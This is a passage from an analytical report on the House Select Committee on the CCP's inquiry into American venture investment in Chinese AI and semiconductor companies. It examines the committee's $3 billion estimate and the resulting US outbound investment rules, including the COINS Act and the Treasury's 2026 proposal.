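The government then took about 10 percent of Intel in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. A Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to court documents described by Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*. Trump later said he had asked for the 10 percent at his meeting with Tan, but Tan's Chinese investments may not have been the reason for the stake. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's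 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) notes that the administration had been holding back the grants since March to renegotiate them. The administration could therefore have pressed for a stake whoever was running Intel.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued over the deal in April 2026, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). He alleges the board gave in to "extortion". Intel's lawyers say it negotiated and won better terms. The court has set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

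Tan remains Intel's chief executive. AsiaOne's *Intel CEO says Chinese frontier AI model adoption has been 'very fast'* (2026) reports that he called Chinese AI models "good enough" at an October 2026 panel. There appears to be no public list of the Chinese holdings he has sold, so Cotton's question remains largely unanswered.

### Qualcomm Ventures

The House Select Committee on the CCP had much less to say about Qualcomm Ventures. In its July letter, it named SenseTime, the self-driving company Zongmu, the computer vision start-up Gantu AI and the chip designer Denglin. Its evidence against Zongmu was that the company operated in an industrial park that promoted, among other things, "military-civilian integration", which is weak evidence about Zongmu itself. The committee made no specific accusation against Gantu AI or Denglin. Denglin later raised HK$1.41 billion in its Hong Kong IPO in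 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

SenseTime was the most serious case. Qualcomm Ventures invested $9.5 million in the facial recognition company in 2017 and the same amount in 2018. Its internal presentation on the deal noted that SenseTime supplied face and vehicle recognition to seven of the ten largest surveillance system integrators, but did not list human rights among the risks. The US government blacklisted SenseTime in 2019. Qualcomm Ventures told the committee that it then sold its stake, finishing by November 2022. A year before the sale was complete, it publicly congratulated SenseTime on winning approval to sell shares in Hong Kong.

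Qualcomm Ventures later tightened its checks and began reviewing a company's customer list for military uses of its products. This was sensible, but it would not necessarily have ruled out SenseTime, since the main objection there was to police surveillance. A customer list may also miss research partners. Two of the firm's later investments, SinoITS and Aplux, have joint AI laboratories with Chinese universities on the Entity List.

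Qualcomm said its investments made up less than 2 percent of those the House Select Committee on the CCP had identified. The table adds up the amounts the committee published.

| Company | Amount | First investment | Committee's main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | $19 million | 2017 | Surveillance of Uyghurs |
| AMEC | $7.1 million | 2006 | Sales to blacklisted companies |
| Aplux | $4 million | December 2022 | Laboratory with a defence university |
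| SinoITS | $2.8 million | April 2021 | Laboratory with a university that does research for the PLA |
| 7Invensun | $1.2 million | 2013 | Eye-tracking work with the PLA's air force |
| Total | $34.1 million | | |

The total is about 1.1 percent of $3 billion, so Qualcomm's statement is correct. The committee gave no amounts for some of the firm's other Chinese investments, including Zongmu and Denglin, but these would have to total about $26 million to raise the share to 2 percent. But the small share does not answer the complaint about SenseTime, because Qualcomm Ventures invested slightly more in that company than GGV did in Megvii.

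### GSR Ventures

In its letter to GSR, the House Select Committee on the CCP focused on Horizon Robotics, which makes AI chips, especially for self-driving cars. It called Horizon "PLA-linked", partly because Horizon had a partnership with Changan, a carmaker partly owned by a state-owned group close to the PLA. That connection is distant, but the committee also cited better evidence: a 2017 conference had recognised Horizon's chief executive for contributions to military-civil fusion.

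The final report adds that Horizon's founder sat on a government AI advisory committee with representatives of the PLA, and that Horizon was listed as a sponsor of a 2018 event for a "military-civilian integration" testing area. These are signs of official favour, but they do not establish that the PLA used Horizon's chips. The House committee discussed Horizon under a heading about blacklisted AI chip companies but did not say that the US had blacklisted it.

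The committee also objected that GSR had invested in a Chinese AI company alongside iFlytek, weeks after iFlytek went on the Entity List in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. The joint investment gave iFlytek no American money, but it suggests the listing did not deter GSR. In the letter, the committee also names a chip company, Smarter Microelectronics, but does not accuse it of anything.

The committee made a stronger case on Moqi, which makes fingerprint scanners and sells to the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. GSR began investing in Moqi in 2018 and held a seat on its board. In an update to its limited partners that year, GSR highlighted Moqi's partnership with one of the ministry's research institutes.

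GSR also had a board seat at Black Lake, which makes software for running factories. The committee counted Black Lake among companies that support the PLA or its contractors because its customers include NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker. Factory software can help an arms maker produce more weapons, but Black Lake could sell it to almost any manufacturer. Black Lake's connection to the military is weaker than that of 4Paradigm, which had a contract with the PLA itself.

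GSR at first refused to tell the committee anything about its renminbi investments. After long negotiations, it said China's "data privacy rules" prevented it from disclosing the exact amounts it had invested in a handful of companies. Privacy is an odd reason to withhold the size of an investment in a company, but the committee itself described China's data laws as vague and said the penalties concerned several firms. Some of those firms also reported pressure from Chinese authorities. GSR may have been protecting its staff in China as well as its business.

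GSR told the House Select Committee on the CCP that it had invested a combined $15 million in the five Chinese companies the committee had flagged. However, the tables in the committee's final report put GSR's investments in Moqi and Black Lake at between $10 million and $20 million each, or at least $20 million for those two alone. The $15 million may cover only renminbi investments, since it appears in a footnote to a passage about them, but the committee does not explain the difference. The committee's total uses the $15 million midpoint for each of the two companies, so it includes $30 million for Moqi and Black Lake, twice what GSR said it had invested in all five.

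## How the report reached $3 billion, and what became of its recommendations

The mismatch in GSR's figures reflects how the committee collected its evidence. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, all five firms identified their investments in AI and chips but gave details about only some of them. The committee also read internal investment memos and interviewed senior executives at several firms. It linked the Chinese companies to the police or the army by relying heavily on public sources, such as Chinese news reports and the companies' own websites. It did not publish the memos or the firms' submissions, so outsiders can check much of what it wrote about the Chinese companies, but not how much the firms invested in them.

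The firms often gave a range instead of an exact amount. For AI companies, the committee used the middle of each range. Six of the AI investments in its tables are ranges, which together total between $55 million and $95 million, so the uncertainty hardly affects the AI total of more than $1.9 billion. The chip figures are much less certain because Walden gave ranges for most of its roughly 140 chip investments, and these add up to between $833 million and $2.25 billion.

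### Pressure from Chinese authorities

Fear may explain some of the gaps. One firm, which the committee did not name, said its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about its funds. A representative of the firm recalled that one of his clients, a general partner, had disappeared and later turned up in a Chinese prison.

Another firm said the Chinese government was "actively pressuring" venture capital firms not to cooperate. The firm's portfolio companies and limited partners also urged it to refuse. Shortly before the inquiry began, Chinese authorities had barred one of its senior employees from leaving the country and gave no explanation. The inquiry cannot have caused the ban, but the ban may well have made the firm's other staff more cautious.

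These accounts are anonymous, and the firms had a reason to emphasize the pressure, since it excused them from answering. But the accounts are plausible, because China had raided American companies and had recently widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data "related to national security and interests". A list of investments in Chinese chip companies could easily fit that description.

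### Rebuilding the total

The table adds up the amounts that the committee published.

| Category | Amount ($ million) | Largest investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies on US lists over human rights | 138 | Intellifusion, 66 |
| AI companies linked to surveillance or forced labour | 24 | Moqi, 15 |
| ByteDance | 1,412 | |
| AI companies on US lists over support for the PLA | 197 | 4Paradigm, 81 |
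| AI companies with other links to the PLA or its contractors | 154 | HAI Robotics, 48 |
| **All AI** | **about 1,925** | |
| **All chip companies (more than 150)** | **over 1,000** | |
| Part of the chip total linked to the PLA | 189 | SMIC, 52 |

The AI categories plus exactly $1 billion in chips would come to about $2.9 billion, so the chip investments must have been slightly larger for the total to reach $3 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) put the chip investments at $1.2 billion in its press release of 8 February 2024. It must have used something close to Walden's lowest figure, because the highest would have taken the total past $4.1 billion. The committee also listed Intellifusion as both an AI company and a maker of AI chips, and did not say whether it counted Walden's $66 million in both totals.

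ByteDance makes up about 73 percent of the AI total. Without ByteDance and the chip companies that the committee did not link to the PLA, about $702 million remains, less than a quarter of the report's $3 billion.

The committee described the $3 billion as going to companies that facilitate human rights abuses, work for the Chinese military, or "strengthen the PRC's semiconductor supply chains". Any Chinese chip company fits the last description, and the committee argued that investing in any of them helps China against the United States. That is a coherent reason to count all 150, but it means much of the total reflects industrial competition rather than support for the army or the police.

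### Is $3 billion too low or too high?

The committee called its total a significant understatement. It had looked at only five firms, two technologies and one kind of investor, and it had incomplete information even about those firms. One of the smaller funds had put more than $700 million into Chinese AI and chip companies since 2010, and the committee's examples cover only a fraction of that.

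Americans very probably invested more than $3 billion in Chinese AI and chips. But the amount that went to companies that help the army or the police may well be less than $3 billion, and many readers would take the headline figure to mean that amount.

One reason is the renminbi funds. Based on the currencies the committee gave, at least $320 million of the $513 million in AI investments outside ByteDance was in renminbi. About $230 million of this came from Sequoia China's renminbi funds, which Sequoia said had no American limited partners. The overlap between renminbi and dollar funds is a good reason to count renminbi investments as American influence, but not as American money.

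Another reason is that some of the links are weak. HAI Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, accounts for nearly a third of the $154 million for AI companies with other PLA links. The committee wrote in its table that HAI had bid on a PLA contract, but its fuller account describes a 2021 attempt to win work from a state-owned aerospace group and does not mention whether HAI succeeded. The case against i-Space, a space company, rests largely on its president's enthusiasm for military-civil fusion and the company's attendance at conferences on the subject. The committee included other companies in the total because of a shared laboratory or a customer. The evidence is much stronger for the cybersecurity company EverSec and the rocket company LandSpace, which had contracts with the PLA, but Sequoia China invested only about $39 million in the two together.

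Scaling the total up to all American investors would overstate their investment in China, because the committee chose firms with a large presence there. A typical American venture firm would have invested much less.

### Contacts, hiring and credibility

The committee argued that, besides providing money, American investors helped Chinese companies expand abroad, advised their managers, found them staff, and made them more credible to other investors.

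Most of the evidence comes from the firms themselves. Walden told the committee that it "often assists its portfolio companies with identifying talent". GGV ran a financial training programme with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one of its partners described himself in an interview as "a part time therapist" to founders facing decisions such as lay-offs. GGV and Walden also described such services to a committee that regarded them as a problem, which makes their accounts more believable than if they had only been advertising to the start-ups that venture firms compete to fund.

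The evidence that this help made a difference is weaker. The committee cited research showing that companies with a foreign venture investor are more likely to list their shares abroad and to work with prestigious banks and law firms. But foreign investors may choose companies that were already likely to do these things. The committee also noted that Chinese sources credit Walden with assisting "technology transfer", but it gave no example of a technology that Walden transferred.

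Expertise also reached China by other routes. Gerald Yin, who founded the chip equipment maker AMEC, had spent much of his career at Applied Materials and Lam Research, American companies in the same field. AMEC would have had his knowledge regardless of who invested in it. The committee concluded from such cases that the United States should remain attractive to talented workers, but investment rules can do little to achieve that.

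The Treasury accepted the committee's general argument that American investors provide more than money. *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the Treasury rule that now governs these investments, says that American investments "are often more valuable than their capital alone" and lists much the same benefits as the committee did, including management help and access to talent. President Biden's executive order had already made this point in August 2023, so the Treasury did not need the committee's report to reach it.

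### The two recommendations

The committee first asked Congress to ban American investment in companies on any of nine US government restriction lists, and in their subsidiaries and parents. The lists included the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to add companies from the report to the 1260H list.

The argument for this is that it is inconsistent to forbid an American company to sell a chip to SMIC while letting an American fund finance SMIC's next competitor or affiliate. But the government usually lists a company only after it has grown, which is too late to stop early investments like Sequoia China's.

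The other recommendation was to restrict investment in whole sectors, such as AI, whether or not a company was on a list. The committee wanted to stop investments before anyone knew whether a start-up would supply the PLA. Such a rule also stops investments in companies that will never work for the army or the police, which may be most companies in those sectors.

The Chinese embassy objected that such restrictions would harm free trade, but China itself restricts foreign investment in some fields, which weakens the objection.

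American critics believed that existing sanctions and export controls could deal with the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress. That is hard to reconcile with Walden's funding of SJSemi after the government had restricted exports to the company. Business groups also worry that foreign firms will take any market share Americans give up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). In that case the United States would lose the profits and China would still get investment, though not necessarily the same contacts and advice.

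### From executive order to law

The US government had begun to restrict investment in whole sectors six months before the committee published its report. Biden's order of 9 August 2023 covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It directed the Treasury to ban the most dangerous investments and require Americans to report others. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

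The Treasury does not review each deal, so investors have to work out for themselves whether it is banned, reportable or neither. For AI, the answer depends on the system's purpose and how much computing power its developer used to train it. The Treasury's rule bans nearly all quantum deals.

Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The House passed the defence act 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to PYMNTS's *Defense Spending Law Restricts US Investment in Chinese Tech Companies*. These votes are weak evidence of support for the investment rules, because the act also authorises military spending.

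The COINS Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the rules and extends them to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Under its main section, the US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the Treasury "may prohibit" investments in the most sensitive technologies but must at least require Americans to report them. A future Treasury secretary could therefore replace a ban with a reporting requirement without new legislation.

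According to the law firm Steptoe, the US Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the 2025 rule stays in force until it does. The Treasury published its proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

The proposal is much stricter on AI. It would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The Treasury calls these "super intelligence" systems, using Trump's preferred term. Officials dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The definition is broad enough to include industrial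 robots, drones and self-driving cars. The proposal would also ban investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to make medicines.

American purchases of publicly traded shares would remain largely exempt. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would also exempt investments of $50,000 or less. A venture firm could no longer invest in a new company like Moonshot AI, but an American could still buy the company's shares once it went public, unless another US restriction applied.

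Enforcement may be difficult. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury had asked for seven new staff and less than $10 million, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

### Can a US endowment still invest in a Chinese AI fund?

Under the rule in force in December 2026, an American university endowment can, for example, put $50 million into a Beijing fund that backs Chinese AI companies, but only on certain conditions.

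The rule covers a limited partner's stake in a foreign fund if the partner knows the fund is likely to buy into Chinese companies in a restricted sector, and the fund then makes a purchase that the rule would restrict if an American made it. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* sets out this test. The endowment in the example knows what the fund does, so it needs an exception.

Two exceptions might apply, according to the text of the rule on CustomsMobile. One covers commitments of up to $2 million, which is far too small. The other requires a binding promise that the fund will not use the endowment's money for restricted deals. With that promise, the endowment can invest the full $50 million, as long as it gets no more than a minority investor's usual rights.

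Without the promise, the endowment's obligations depend on what the fund buys. If the fund backs a company whose AI system meets the rule's criteria for a ban, the endowment has made a prohibited investment. If the system meets only the criteria for reporting, the endowment must notify the Treasury. The October proposal would remove the reporting-only category for AI by banning investment in every Chinese developer. The act keeps an exception for some limited partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so a promise from the fund may still be enough.

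The promise does more to protect the endowment than to advance American policy. A fund could invest the endowment's $50 million in restaurants and put $50 million from other investors into AI. The endowment would have obeyed the law, but the AI companies would have received just as much money.

The Treasury left another gap in its 2024 draft, which would exempt investments under commitments that were already binding when Biden signed the order. The exemption would cover money that American limited partners promised to HongShan in 2022.

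### What Congress and the Treasury adopted

The second recommendation has largely become law, although Congress left the Treasury to decide which technologies to ban. The first, a ban on investing in listed companies whatever they made, has made less progress. Under the October proposal, a deal that an American would otherwise only have to report would become illegal if the Chinese company or one of its affiliates is on the 1260H list, the Entity List or certain others. This would apply only to deals that already fall under the rules for a restricted technology.

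The act also allows, but does not require, the president to impose sanctions on companies with significant operations in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. A president could use these powers against companies like Megvii.

The report's influence on the COINS Act is hard to measure. Rhodium Group writes that the House committee "catalyzed" the act, but this credits the committee's work in general. Moolenaar, its present chairman, welcomed the act in a statement quoted by Kharon, complaining that "the hard-earned money of American retirees and investors" had built up China's military. The report contains the same complaint about retirees' savings. But members of Congress had been proposing limits on outbound investment for years, and Biden's order came first. The report probably helped the act's supporters by providing company names and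 dollar amounts, but Congress might well have passed the act anyway.

### American investment since 2023

The Treasury says it received about 100 notifications of American investments in AI and chips in the first 21 months of the new rules. They came from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals.

That is about 57 a year, almost exactly the average Weinstein and Luong found for Chinese AI deals with American investors from 2015 to 2021. The match is a coincidence and does not mean that investment has held steady, because the Treasury's figure includes chips and leaves out AI deals too minor to report and any that Americans made illegally or abandoned because of the ban. The Treasury also did not publish the amounts invested.

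Some deals are also hard to classify. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, an AI start-up that began in China and moved its legal home to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. The October proposal would cover companies whose main business is in China, wherever they are headquartered, and companies that a Chinese person or entity can direct. It would also require Americans who run foreign firms to report certain deals they direct, which could affect an American partner at a fund like HongShan.

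The COINS Act should produce better figures, because it requires the Treasury to send Congress a list of all notifications, with an analysis of trends, by June 2027.
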